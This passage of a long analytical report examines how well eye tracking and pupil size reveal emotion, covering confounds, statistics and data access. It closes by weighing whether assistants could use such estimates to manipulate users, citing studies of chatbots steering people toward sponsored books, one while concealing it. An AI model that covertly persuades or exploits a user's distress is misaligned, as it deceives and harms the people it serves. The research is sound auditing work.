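Across 47 people and 32 clips, the correlation between predicted and self-reported arousal rose from 0.26 to 0.65 after correction. Two simpler corrections, one of them a linear formula, left it at 0.26.

That is a large gain, but several of the study's choices make it hard to apply to an assistant. Pansara and colleagues averaged pupil size only over the parts of each clip that ten viewers had marked as emotionally important, and a live system has no such marks. They also refitted the brightness model to each clip, which normally forces the leftover signal to average zero over that clip. The viewers had marked some boring clips in full, so the "arousal" part of pupil size would have averaged near zero for those clips whatever the person felt. Some of the gain may therefore come from the marking.

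The score also depended heavily on how the researchers derived the labels. Participants rated 12 emotions, and the researchers condensed those ratings into valence and arousal. With another standard method of condensing the same ratings, the correlation between corrected pupil size and arousal was only 0.33.

A more complex model reached 0.765, but its inputs included the predicted response to each clip's brightness, so stimulus leakage may have raised its score.

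On still images in a normally lit room, the brightness model's estimate of pupil size was off by 7.7% on average. For a 4 mm pupil that is 0.31 mm, nearly four times the effect of an unpleasant sound on pupil size. Averaging over several seconds cancels some of this error, but a system that updates every second would benefit less.

Correcting pupil size for brightness did much less outside the laboratory. Fanourakis and Chanel (2022), in *Attenuation of the dynamic pupil light response during screen viewing*, recorded 140 people playing a shooting game at gaming events. They estimated brightness from the screen's pixels and corrected for it with a standard pupil model that wasn't calibrated to each player. They then tested the correction by training a network to predict the screen's brightness from the corrected pupil signal, which it should be unable to do if the correction removed the light's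 effect.

| Pupil signal | Predicts screen brightness (CCC) | Predicts exciting game events (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Correction that assumes the pupil adjusts instantly | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Correction that allows for the pupil's delay | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The correction that removed less of the effect of light predicted exciting events better. Gunfire lights up the screen, so leftover brightness helped predict combat. Brightness alone, with no eye data, scored 0.14. None of the models could predict the players' own ratings of their arousal (CCC below 0.05), although Fanourakis and Chanel suggest that delays and inconsistencies in those ratings may partly explain this.

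An auditor should ask a vendor for figures on how well the corrected signal predicts brightness, how well brightness alone predicts the emotion labels, and how well the system predicts what users say they feel. This check is still needed when the room lighting is bright and steady. *eSEE-d* used room lighting intended to keep the effect of changes in the film small, but in half of the 48 participants pupil size still correlated with the film's brightness at 0.2 or more. A correlation of 0.2 is not far below the best that GLASS reached with its emotion labels.

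### Mental effort

Hard thinking widens the pupil even when the task has no emotional content, as de Winter and colleagues showed with multiplication problems. Holding more digits in memory also widens it, according to the review *Pupillometry*. The hard sums in the table above widened the pupil by 0.21 mm on dim screens, more than twice the effect of unpleasant sounds in a similar experiment. Of the 242 papers on thinking and emotion that *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* reviewed, 75% used pupil size to measure mental effort and 25% studied emotional arousal.

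Mental effort can hide the effect of emotion on the pupils. In *Prefrontal inhibition of threat processing reduces working memory interference*, people did easy and hard memory tasks, sometimes under threat. Their pupils were wider during the hard tasks, but threat had no clear effect overall. Pupils were widest when the task was hard and the person was under threat, so emotion may have added to the effect of effort. The experiment had usable data from only 13 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

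The system would report effort as high arousal whenever a user calculates, compares options or tries to remember something. This could also be unfair. *Pupillometry* describes an experiment in which people with lower aptitude test scores showed stronger pupil responses to complex problems, presumably because they had to try harder. If the system mistook this effort for emotion, it would rate people as more upset the more they struggled with a form.

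Timing might help separate mental effort from emotion. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* notes that the pupil's response to effort fades soon after the thinking stops, while emotional responses tend to last longer. But someone who spends five minutes on a difficult letter keeps thinking throughout, so there may be no pause that would reveal the difference.

An auditor can test for this error cheaply by giving people easy and hard sums with no reward, no time limit and the same screen brightness, then asking how calm they felt after each set. The ratings matter because some people find arithmetic stressful. For those who say they stayed calm, the system should give about the same arousal estimate for both sets.

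### Task and screen layout

A system that uses gaze alone avoids most of the trouble with pupil size, but a person's task strongly affects where they look. A reader's eyes move along the lines in short jumps, while someone looking for a button makes wider ones. A model trained on people watching films may mistake either pattern for a change in emotion.

Cherng and colleagues tested how task and emotion affect the time people take to start an eye movement. After each sound, people had to look either at a target or at the opposite side of the screen. They took about 145 milliseconds to start looking toward the target and 202 to start looking the opposite way. Whether the sound had been calm or exciting changed the average by at most 3 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from chance. However, this is only one measure of gaze, and the eye movement came more than a second after the sound ended.

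Page layout can also affect the estimate. A laptop camera usually sits above the screen, and a person's upper eyelids come down as they read down the page. If the rent arrears are in the last line of the man's letter, the camera records lowered eyes and partly covered pupils when he checks the figure. A system could report sadness or tiredness when he has only reached the end of the page. An auditor can test for this by showing the same neutral text at the top, bottom, left and right of the screen, and then as one long column and two short ones. The estimate should not change with the text's position.

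People also look away from a screen or a face to think. The auditor can ask an easy factual question and a hard one, neither personal, and check whether the system reports withdrawal or distress when people look away before answering the hard one.

### Differences between people

Even in a well-controlled experiment, the pupil does not respond to emotion in everyone. When Pan and colleagues analysed their 28 listeners individually, 11 showed no detectable pupil difference between unpleasant and neutral sounds at any brightness. Those listeners showed no difference in skin conductance either, so the sounds may not have affected their bodies. The effect across the group was still statistically large, so an average can mislead about individuals. Each person's average also came from 180 unpleasant and 180 neutral sounds, whereas an assistant has to judge a single moment.

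Published error rates for particular groups are scarce, partly because researchers often exclude the people for whom errors seem most likely.

**Age.** Pupils get smaller with age, and the standard formula that Fanourakis and Chanel describe for predicting pupil size includes age. Most of the experiments used young adults. The gamers' average age was 22, and the students in the experiment with zombies and magic tricks were all 20 to 24. These samples can't provide an error rate for people over 65.

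**Eye colour, head movement and glasses.** *Small head movements increase and colour noise in data* (Holmqvist, Örbom and Zemblys, 2021) cites earlier findings that blue eyes give noisier recordings than brown ones. It also reports that tiny head movements, such as those from breathing and balance, added noise in all five trackers tested, and that software can mistake this noise for the eye's slow drift. A person with a tremor might therefore get a different estimate from a system that relies on drift, as EmoGaze does. Belopolsky and Perdreau found that glasses increase webcam error. These results concern errors in measuring the eye, and none gives an error rate for emotion.

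**Medication and other substances.** Many drugs alter the chemical signals that control pupil size. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* also lists caffeine, alcohol, lack of sleep and mental health conditions as influences. Kim and colleagues excluded anyone taking psychotropic medication, such as antidepressants, so their findings may not apply to users who take it.

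Some autistic people avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable, and a system could mistake this for fear or lack of interest. Pansara and colleagues excluded people with autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. They screened 130 people, enrolled 55 and analysed 47. They dropped the other eight for problems such as poor recordings or identical answers to every question, and those eight people's ratings disagreed strongly with everyone else's. These exclusions make the data cleaner, but they also remove people who may react unusually, so the 0.65 correlation doesn't apply to them.

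**Social anxiety and culture.** In an experiment by Tönsing and colleagues, people with a high fear of eye contact looked at a stranger as much as people with a low fear did. A system that treats averted eyes as a sign of anxiety could therefore miss anxious users and flag calm ones. It could also misjudge people who look away out of respect, which Liang and colleagues mention as a custom in much of East Asia. Neither study tested an emotion recognition system, so neither provides an error rate.

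For each group, an auditor has to measure directly how often the system reports high arousal when people say they are calm, and how often it misses high arousal when they say they are worked up. Overall accuracy could be high even if the system is nearly always wrong for a few users.

### Whether the body shows an emotion at all

Some psychologists doubt the assumption made so far, that the eyes carry an emotional signal which better engineering could isolate. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues, reviewed the evidence on faces and concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the expressions that go with an emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with several emotions.

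Barrett's theory of constructed emotion explains why this might be so. In this theory, the brain creates an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations based on past experience and the present situation. A racing heart can be part of fear before an operation or excitement before a wedding. If the theory is right, no bodily pattern always accompanies fear and only fear, so a more accurate camera couldn't find one.

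The opposing view goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, people everywhere can recognise a small set of basic emotions, each with its own facial and biological signs. If that is right, the failures described above are mostly measurement problems, and better sensors and more varied training data should reduce them.

People who build emotion estimators can reply that even if Ekman is wrong, they can still estimate valence and arousal without naming emotions. This is easier, because a system can detect that someone is activated without telling fear from excitement. Barrett's own theory also treats valence and arousal as basic features of how people feel. Personal calibration can account for differences between people by teaching the system what is normal for each user.

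The reply is partly right about arousal and pupil size. Wider pupils accompany emotional sounds and pictures on average, and Pansara and colleagues showed that a short calibration can capture how one person's pupils respond to one screen. But "arousal" can mean the activation of the body or how activated a person feels, and these may differ. In the experiment with unpleasant sounds, listeners whose pupils responded more also had a stronger skin conductance response (r = 0.46), but they didn't report a bigger difference in arousal (r = 0.04). This suggests that pupil size tracks bodily activation more closely than it tracks how activated a person feels.

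Calibration also can't fix a signal that has several causes. Suppose a user's pupils widen by 0.2 mm both when they are upset and when they do a hard sum. Even if the system measures both responses perfectly, it can't use them to distinguish distress from mental effort. Calibration also can't help if a person's pupils don't respond to emotion.

Calibration is a weaker reply when the system has only gaze. Where a person looks depends on what is on the screen, so a system calibrated on one page may be wrong on the next. Valence is the bigger problem, because O'Dwyer and colleagues found that gaze correlated with it in one setting but not in another. Calibration might help a system detect when a particular person's gaze is unusual during a familiar task, but the system would need other information to tell whether the cause is emotion, difficulty or a new page layout.

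### A hard paragraph on a dim screen

Suppose a calm user reads a difficult paragraph about tenancy law late at night. The system learned the user's normal pupil size when the screen background was 16 cd/m², and the user has since dimmed it to 2 cd/m². The system reports high arousal when the pupil is at least 0.07 mm wider than normal, which is roughly how much wider pupils are when people hear exciting sounds rather than calm ones.

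Based on the experiments above, the dim screen widens the pupil by 0.76 mm and the effort widens it by about 0.21 mm. The total is 0.97 mm, nearly 14 times the threshold, so the system reports high arousal. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different people, the effort figure comes from arithmetic rather than reading, and the effects of light and effort aren't simply additive.

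A brightness correction that removed 90% of the light's effect would leave a change of 0.08 mm, which is over the threshold. Effort would add 0.21 mm, bringing the total to 0.29 mm. Even if the correction were perfect, the change from effort would be three times the threshold. Adding gaze probably wouldn't help, because people pause longer and look back more often when a text is hard, and the system could take that as a sign that something on the page upset them.

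To test whether a system mistakes the effects of hard text or a dim screen for emotional arousal, an auditor can show readers two emotionally neutral paragraphs, one easy and one hard, each on a bright and a dim screen. Readers rate their own arousal after each reading. The auditor should also include a third paragraph that is upsetting but easy to read, because a system that never reports high arousal would pass the four neutral tests.

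The test also needs enough readers. If 30 calm readers produce no false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs about 60 calm readers with no false alarms, and a separate 60 for each group the vendor says the system works for.

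## Work out how much the estimate can reveal

The best correlation that GLASS reached from gaze was about 0.30. A signal that weak may not threaten anyone's privacy if the system estimates a passing feeling, but it could add up over hours of watching if the system estimates a lasting mood. The calculations below use 0.30 as an example of a weak score and 0.68 as an example of a strong one. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the 0.68 for valence estimated from people's words, not their gaze.

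### Floors and ceilings

A published score is a lower bound on how much someone can infer from a recording, because a better model may infer more. GLASS did better than simple eye statistics on the same interviews, and there is no reason to think it has reached the limit. A company that keeps its recordings may therefore be able to infer more from them later by running newer models on them.

A score is a lower bound on how much the estimate can reveal only if the test was sound. Stimulus leakage can raise the score, and so can adding extreme cases, as Ma and colleagues did with the GLASS data.

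Correlation can also miss a relation that isn't a straight line. Pupils widen for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so pupil size could have a correlation near 0 with valence and still reveal that a person is not looking at something neutral.

To find a ceiling, a reviewer has to look at the data instead of the model. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a coin landed. An emotion estimate comes at the end of a chain: the feeling affects the eyes, the camera records them, the device passes some data on, and an app turns that data into an estimate. A rule called the data-processing inequality then applies:

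I(feeling; estimate) ≤ I(feeling; data passed on) ≤ I(feeling; recording)

where I is the information that two things share. Each step can lose information about the feeling, but no step can add any. If the picture is too coarse to show a pupil widening by half a millimetre, no later model can recover the change. If a laptop tells an app only "looking at the page" or "looking away", once a minute, the app can't learn more than one bit a minute from the eyes, however good its software is.

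That ceiling is loose. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 0.07 bits per five-second window, as shown below, or roughly 0.8 bits over the twelve windows in a minute. The yes-or-no signal can carry slightly more, up to one bit, but "looking away" probably reveals much less than that about emotion.

The chain also assumes that the app has no other information. An app that can read the man's letter to his landlord can match the moment he looked away to the sentence he had reached. The same signal may then reveal more than it would alone, but it still adds at most one bit a minute to what the letter reveals.

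### What noisy labels hide

People don't rate their own feelings consistently. Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, measured the problem by asking people the same emotion question twice, either within one survey or in a second survey soon afterwards. About 27% of the variation in the ratings was error. The remaining 73% is the reliability of the labels, and it limits the score that a test can show:

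observed r = true r × √reliability

The square root of 0.73 is 0.85, so even a system that measured everyone's feelings perfectly would correlate at only 0.85 with such ratings. Dividing by 0.85 corrects for this, so an observed correlation of 0.30 would mean a true correlation of 0.35, and an observed 0.68 would mean 0.80.

The correction suits the 0.68 better, because those labels were people's own ratings. For GLASS, nobody knows how reliable the speech models' labels were. Suppose they correlated at 0.65 with the emotion the survivors displayed, about what the winning speech system scored on podcasts. If the speech models and GLASS made unrelated errors, the true correlation for gaze would be 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or 0.46. If they shared errors, the true correlation could be lower than 0.30.

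Reliability also depends on what the ratings are used for. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a review of research that surveys people repeatedly during daily life, separates errors in a person's average from errors in comparing one moment with another. *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being* reports the reliability of a set of nine questions about positive feelings as 0.97 for differences between people and 0.86 for changes within a person. Tested against those ratings, a perfect system could score 0.98 at ranking people by their usual mood and 0.93 at tracking changes in one person's mood.

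The formula corrects only for random error, so it doesn't account for people who always say they are fine. A vendor can also make a poor score look good by assuming a very low reliability, so it should report the uncorrected score too.

### What a correlation of 0.30 is worth

If feelings and estimates each follow a bell curve and have a linear relationship (a bivariate normal model), we can convert the correlation r into more familiar quantities.

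| Quantity | Formula | r = 0.30 | r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation accounted for | r² | 9% | 46% |
| Correct on whether someone is above or below the median | ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π | 60% | 74% |
| Information per window | −½ × log₂(1 − r²) | 0.07 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Typical error, compared with always guessing the average | √(1 − r²) | 95% | 73% |

The arcsine is in radians. *CL*, a teaching note on effect sizes (Wuensch, 2015), takes the second formula from a 1994 paper by Dunlap and applies it to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If a man is taller than average, his son has a 63% chance of being taller than average too. An estimate with an r of 0.30 is a slightly worse guide to a person's feelings than a father's height is to his son's height.

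The estimate reveals very little from one window of one person's gaze. It picks the correct side of the median 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and reduces the typical error by only 5%. At a correlation of 0.68, the estimate is useful but still puts about one person in four on the wrong side of the median.

These figures are approximations, because people are near neutral much of the time and their feelings don't follow a bell curve exactly. A vendor with real data should count the correct answers directly.

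### Why most alarms can be wrong

Products often look for a state that is uncommon, such as distress. Take a system with 75% sensitivity (it catches 75% of distressed moments) and 75% specificity (it correctly passes over 75% of the others). Suppose that a user is distressed 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments:

- 100 are distressed, and the system flags 75 of them.
- 900 are not, and the system flags 225 of them.

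So 75 of the 300 alarms are right, or 25%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity t and a state present a share p of the time,

share of alarms that are right = s·p ÷ [s·p + (1 − t)·(1 − p)]

If both rates were 60%, only 14% of alarms would be right, hardly better than the 10% from flagging moments at random. The absence of an alarm is more reliable. If both rates were 75%, about 96% of the moments the system didn't flag would be free of distress, though 90% of all moments are free of distress anyway.

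Whether 25% is good enough depends on the use. An employer who acted on each alarm would be wrong about the employee three times out of four. An advertiser might still find it useful, because showing an ad only at flagged moments would reach distressed people two and a half times as often as showing it at random.

Each alarm triples the odds that the user is distressed, because an alarm is three times as likely when the user is distressed (75%) as when they aren't (25%). The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9 after one alarm, 9 to 9 after two, and 27 to 9 after three, which is a 75% chance of distress. This assumes that the user's state doesn't change between alarms and that errors are independent from one alarm to the next, which they usually aren't.

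### Adding up many windows

Suppose a system scores n separate windows of eye movement and averages the scores to estimate a mood that stays the same throughout. Let r be the correlation of one window's score with the mood, and c the correlation between the scores of two windows. Put scores and mood on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging leaves the covariance with the mood at r but reduces the variance of the score to (1 + (n − 1)·c) ÷ n. Dividing r by the square root of that variance gives the correlation of the average with the mood:

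r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)·c)

If the windows have only the mood in common, c is r², or 0.09 for an r of 0.30. Random errors then cancel out, and averaging 20 windows raises r to 0.81. But windows usually share errors too. All evening, the man's glasses sit at the same angle, his screen stays dim, and his eyelids droop by the same amount. Averaging can't remove these shared errors, so it helps less when c is higher.

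| Windows averaged (r = 0.30 for one) | c = 0.09 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

An estimate from 20 windows would correctly place someone's mood above or below the median about 80% of the time if c is 0.09 and 64% of the time if c is 0.5. The correlation can't exceed r ÷ √c, however long the system watches. So c matters more than the number of hours, yet gaze studies rarely report it.

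GLASS allows a rough estimate of c over a few seconds. Its best correlation was 0.285 with two seconds of input and 0.297 with ten. If ten seconds had worked like five two-second windows with independent errors, the correlation would have risen to 0.55. The much smaller rise implies a c of about 0.9. This is rough because GLASS doesn't simply average its windows, and its correlations varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between runs. For simple eye statistics, the same calculation gives a c of only 0.14 between two and five seconds, and extending the input to ten seconds brought no further improvement.

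Over days and weeks, the best available stand-ins for c come from experiments that measured the same people's eyes twice. In *Investigating the test–retest reliability and behavioral correlates of pupil responses*, Bényei and Pajkossy (2026) ran two experiments in which people did a memory task in two sessions, about 20 days apart in the first experiment. Resting pupil size correlated between sessions at 0.79 in one experiment and 0.84 in the other. For gaze alone, *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes* reports correlations between sessions of 0.54 to 0.78 for how long people looked at features such as arms and mouths. If c is between 0.54 and 0.84, endless averaging would raise an r of 0.30 to between 0.33 and 0.41.

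These correlations are between raw measurements, and an emotion model's scores could be more or less stable. They do show that people have lasting habits of looking and lasting differences in pupil size, and a system may mistake either for a lasting mood. Perquin and Bompas (2019), in *Reliability and correlates of intraindividual variability in the oculomotor system*, tested more than 100 healthy people in three experiments. Most measures of how their eyes varied were stable over time, but the measures did not correlate with people's own reports of mind wandering, impulsivity or signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An eye measure can therefore be very consistent without revealing anything about the mental trait someone hopes to find.

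A system can lower c by subtracting each person's usual values, as personal calibration does. But if someone has felt low for as long as the system has recorded them, the subtraction also removes the signs of that low mood, leaving only evidence of change.

### A lasting mood and a single moment

The averaging formula applies only while the thing being estimated stays the same. If the man feels dread on rereading the sum he owes and it passes in five seconds, the system has one window in which to detect it. Watching him for the next hour helps interpret those five seconds only by showing how his eyes usually behave. If he has been low for a month, every session in that month contributes to the estimate.

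Some feelings are stable enough for this to matter. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* found that 48% to 57% of the variation in ratings of feeling sad, lonely or insecure came from lasting differences between people. Ratings of feeling cheerful or relaxed changed more from one survey to the next.

Those percentages also mean that a system could score well without ever detecting that someone felt worse than an hour ago. Suppose it knew each person's average sadness exactly and gave that average as its estimate every time. Across everyone's ratings, its correlation would be between √0.48 and √0.57, or about 0.69 to 0.75. A vendor who claims to detect momentary emotion should therefore report the correlation within each person separately from the correlation across people.

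Few researchers have followed people's eyes and moods for long. The closest test is *MoodPupilar* (Islam, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). For four weeks, an app on 25 people's phones filmed their eyes for ten seconds whenever they unlocked the phone or opened certain apps. It estimated the size of the pupil relative to the iris about 12 times a day, and participants rated their mood up to three times a day. A model then classified a new person's average valence and arousal for the day as low or high. Its correlation with the right answers was 0.15 for valence and 0.12 for arousal (the Matthews coefficient, which is r for two-class results).

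The paper also reports the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on low days and on high days. This was 0.63 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, where guessing would normally get 0.50. But five of the seven older methods in the same comparison scored 0.60 for valence, and four of those five had a slightly negative correlation, a combination that no single test can produce. One explanation is that everybody in one of the five test groups had only high-valence days. A model that always predicted "high" would then score 1 on that group and 0.5 on the other four, for an average of 0.60, so the 0.63 would be barely better than guessing.

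A day of pupil readings evidently revealed little here. But phone cameras measure pupils badly, and the paper describes no correction for light, so the result is a lower bound obtained with poor equipment. With recordings of the face from the same four-week project, estimates of the daily average were also no better than estimates at a given moment. *MoodCam* (Islam, Zhang and Bae, 2024) reports the chance that its model would rank a randomly chosen high case above a low one, for which guessing gets 0.50. For valence, it was 0.64 both at a given moment and for the daily average. For arousal, it was 0.63 at a given moment and 0.58 for the daily average.

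Much stronger results come from clinics. In *Eye‐Tracking Phenotypes Across the Depressive Spectrum*, Chen and Huang (2026) gave 183 people a series of tasks under controlled conditions, such as following a moving dot and deliberately looking away from a target. Models using the eye recordings accounted for 60% to 85% of the variation in psychiatrist-rated depression severity, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77 to 0.92, even though the tracker ran at only 60 Hz. So weak scores from phones don't show that eyes reveal little about a lasting condition.

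The design favoured a high score, though. A third of the participants had major depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had neither, so severity varied far more than it would among ordinary users. Each test used only about 27 people, and Chen and Huang have not yet tried the models at another hospital. The even split also understates the share of alarms that would be false where depression is less common. If a test had 93% sensitivity and specificity, 87% of its alarms would be correct in a group where a third of people were depressed, but only 41% would be correct if 5% were.

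An assistant can't ask its user to perform such tasks every morning, and the phone studies can't show what a better camera would find in ordinary use. The smart glasses from Shen and colleagues might provide such a test, but the team leaves studies lasting weeks or months to future work. Until someone runs one, a vendor who claims to track mood over time should measure c on separate days, in different rooms and light, and report how the score on new people changes as the number of days grows.

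## Judge whether an assistant could use it to manipulate

The harm an emotion estimate can do depends on how the assistant uses it. Suppose the assistant concludes from eye data that the man with the rent arrears is distressed. With that same estimate, it could offer to explain the repayment terms in simpler language, or it could pick that moment to recommend an expensive loan from a company that pays for referrals.

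### Manipulation and helpful adaptation

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them room to think. Manipulation gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Emotional manipulation does this by exploiting a person's emotional state. Manipulation differs from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

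Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A loan pitch timed to the man's distress would wrong him even if he turned it down. If he accepted and the loan left him worse off, the outcome would harm him too.

Helpful adaptation uses the same kind of information to serve the person's own goal, and it would still work if the person knew about it. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested an example with 36 people, who read short texts while wearing Meta's Aria research glasses and then talked with an assistant. In one condition the assistant had an analysis of where they had paused and reread, and in the other it had only the text. People recalled 96.3% of the facts with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other. Scores on questions about deeper understanding were about the same (51.9% and 49.1%).

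That assistant responded to reading difficulty, not emotion, and it sometimes got the difficulty wrong. One reader complained that it took rereading as a sign of struggle, when they had reread the parts they understood best. But Danry and colleagues had told the assistant to hedge and to check with the reader before explaining anything, so a reader could correct it. Users can't correct an assistant this way when it is using a sales tactic they don't know about.

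Other helpful uses don't require an emotion estimate either. *Eye2Recall* (2025) describes an assistant that asks older adults about the parts of a photo they looked at. Most of its 12 participants were satisfied with the conversations, though two weren't sure the questions followed their gaze. *GazeSummary* (2026) used gaze to decide what a summary of an academic text should cover, and readers found these summaries more useful than ones based on the text alone.

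For an assistant to use eye data for emotional manipulation, several conditions have to hold:

- The assistant receives usable eye data.
- It infers something about the person's state from the data.
- Someone gains from influencing the person.
- The assistant has a way to act on the estimate.
- The action works, and works better than it would have without the eye data.

If the first condition fails, the assistant may still manipulate people, but it has to do so by other means.

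### What eye data reaches the assistant

Developers use Google's Live API to build voice and video assistants on its Gemini models. The API accepts at most one video frame per second, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. The *limits and specs* for Firebase, Google's app-building platform, recommend frames of 768 by 768 pixels.

Video sampled at one frame per second loses most of what an eye tracker measures. A 30-millisecond saccade has a 3% chance of coinciding with a frame, and a single frame can't show how fast the eye was moving. A 0.15-second blink has a 15% chance of appearing in a frame, so the model has no record of when most blinks happened or how long they lasted.

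Slow changes are easier to detect in the frames. Someone who blinks 15 times a minute, for 0.15 seconds each time, would have closed eyes in about 22 of the 600 frames sent in ten minutes. If the person started blinking twice as often, that number would rise to about 45, a large enough difference to notice. Over a single minute, the expected number would rise only from about 2 to 4 or 5, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

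Resolution limits what the model can detect about the pupil. If a face fills a third of a 768-pixel frame, the iris is about 22 pixels wide, about the same as in the tablet recordings described earlier. In those recordings, a pupil that widened by half a millimetre would have grown by less than a pixel. The model still gets a rough gaze direction, head position and facial expression once a second. The low frame rate therefore removes much more of the eye signals than of the facial signals that an emotion estimate could use.

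These limits apply to the video the model receives, but an app may be able to analyse the camera's full output on the device and send the model only the results. Danry and colleagues built a system that worked roughly this way. Software computed the gaze direction locally, and a language model received a picture every half second with a red dot where the wearer was looking. A reviewer should therefore ask what the app sends besides video and which software produced it.

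The guide also describes a setting called "affective dialog", which lets Gemini adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. The guide lists it among the audio features, so "expression" probably refers to the voice. Because developers have to switch the setting on, a vendor can say whether it is on. Other companies' assistants may have different limits and settings, and a reviewer should ask for those too.

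Headsets can give apps far more. On Android XR, Google's system for headsets and glasses, apps can get the position and orientation of the user's eyes, according to Google's *XR ANDROID eye tracking*. The data comes in a coarse version, meant for animating avatars, and a more accurate fine version. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* lists a separate permission for each version and another for tracking facial expressions. Android classes all three permissions as "dangerous", so an app has to ask the user for them while it is running.

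These permissions control access to the data, but their descriptions don't limit what an app may infer from it. If a user lets an app move an avatar's eyes, the app could also feed that data to an emotion model. Road to VR's *Google Confirms Android XR Allows Passthrough Camera Access* reports that apps can also request the face-tracking cameras, but receive only an "avatar video stream". That may hide the user's appearance, but an avatar that copies the user's expressions would still reveal those expressions.

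Meta's Quest Pro passes gaze direction and eyelid closure to software. Apple's Vision Pro also tracks the eyes, but a headset can do this without passing the data to apps. So reviewers need to check the developer documentation for the exact version of the system to see which data apps receive.

Many smart glasses have no eye cameras to provide such data, which is why the *GazeSummary* experiment used a tracker fixed to a laptop.

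### What the man's words already reveal

An assistant that reads a person's messages may not need to track their gaze to estimate their emotions. PAIR, a conversational agent built by Quan and colleagues, estimated valence from text alone, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.681 with users' own ratings. Quan and colleagues call the system multimodal because it responds with speech, colours and an animated avatar. Participants typed about 80% of their accounts and spoke the rest, which a web browser transcribed before the model processed them.

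Besides the message itself, PAIR had an interview from the first day, one event the participant had already rated, and a summary of earlier sessions. To see how much PAIR's method contributed, Quan and colleagues ran two simpler methods on the same accounts. A word list that scores each word for pleasantness reached a correlation of 0.318. The same language model without PAIR's step-by-step reasoning about the event reached 0.640, so most of PAIR's performance came from the model's ordinary ability to understand what people wrote.

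The correlation of 0.681 is probably higher than an everyday assistant would reach. The 19 participants, aged 18 to 33, were describing emotional events to a system designed for that, while someone who wants help with a letter may not mention feelings at all. Quan and colleagues also pooled 1,093 sessions, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between cheerful and gloomy people rather than changes in one person.

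PAIR was much worse at estimating arousal, with a correlation of 0.236. When Quan and colleagues grouped the ratings into low and high, PAIR was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. One participant said PAIR took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry.

Eye signals might help most with arousal. If the words and the eyes make unrelated errors, and their estimates correlate with the feeling at w and g, the best combination of the two has a correlation R given by

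R² = (w² + g² − 2w²g²) ÷ (1 − w²g²)

With w at 0.68 and g at 0.30, R is 0.70, so gaze adds almost nothing. With w at 0.24, as for PAIR's arousal estimates, and the same g, R is 0.37, which is a real improvement on a poor score. In this second case, the 0.30 is an example, not a measured score for arousal.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that when the user is speaking, the voice reveals much more about arousal than gaze does. In one earlier comparison, adding gaze to speech barely improved the arousal estimates. Gaze would therefore be useful mainly when the user is silent, such as when the man is reading his draft and has typed nothing for a minute. Even then, the text on the screen would provide much of the information.

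Users can't easily tell how accurate the estimates are. PAIR's participants rated how well it understood them, and these ratings were largely unrelated to the size of its errors. The participants never saw the estimates and were judging the conversation. An assistant that is wrong about a person's feelings may therefore still seem perceptive.

### Who gains, and how an assistant could act

Companies already have commercial incentives to influence users. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that language models are expensive to run and that companies have begun to experiment with sponsored content in chats. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*,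 argue that all three sources of income reward apps for keeping people in the conversation.

An assistant also has the means to manipulate, because it decides which options to mention, how to order and describe them, and when to bring them up. This requires no special access, so a reviewer can usually assume this condition is met and concentrate on the others.

### Persuasion without sensors

Several large experiments show that chatbots can influence people without measuring anything about their bodies. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

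| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

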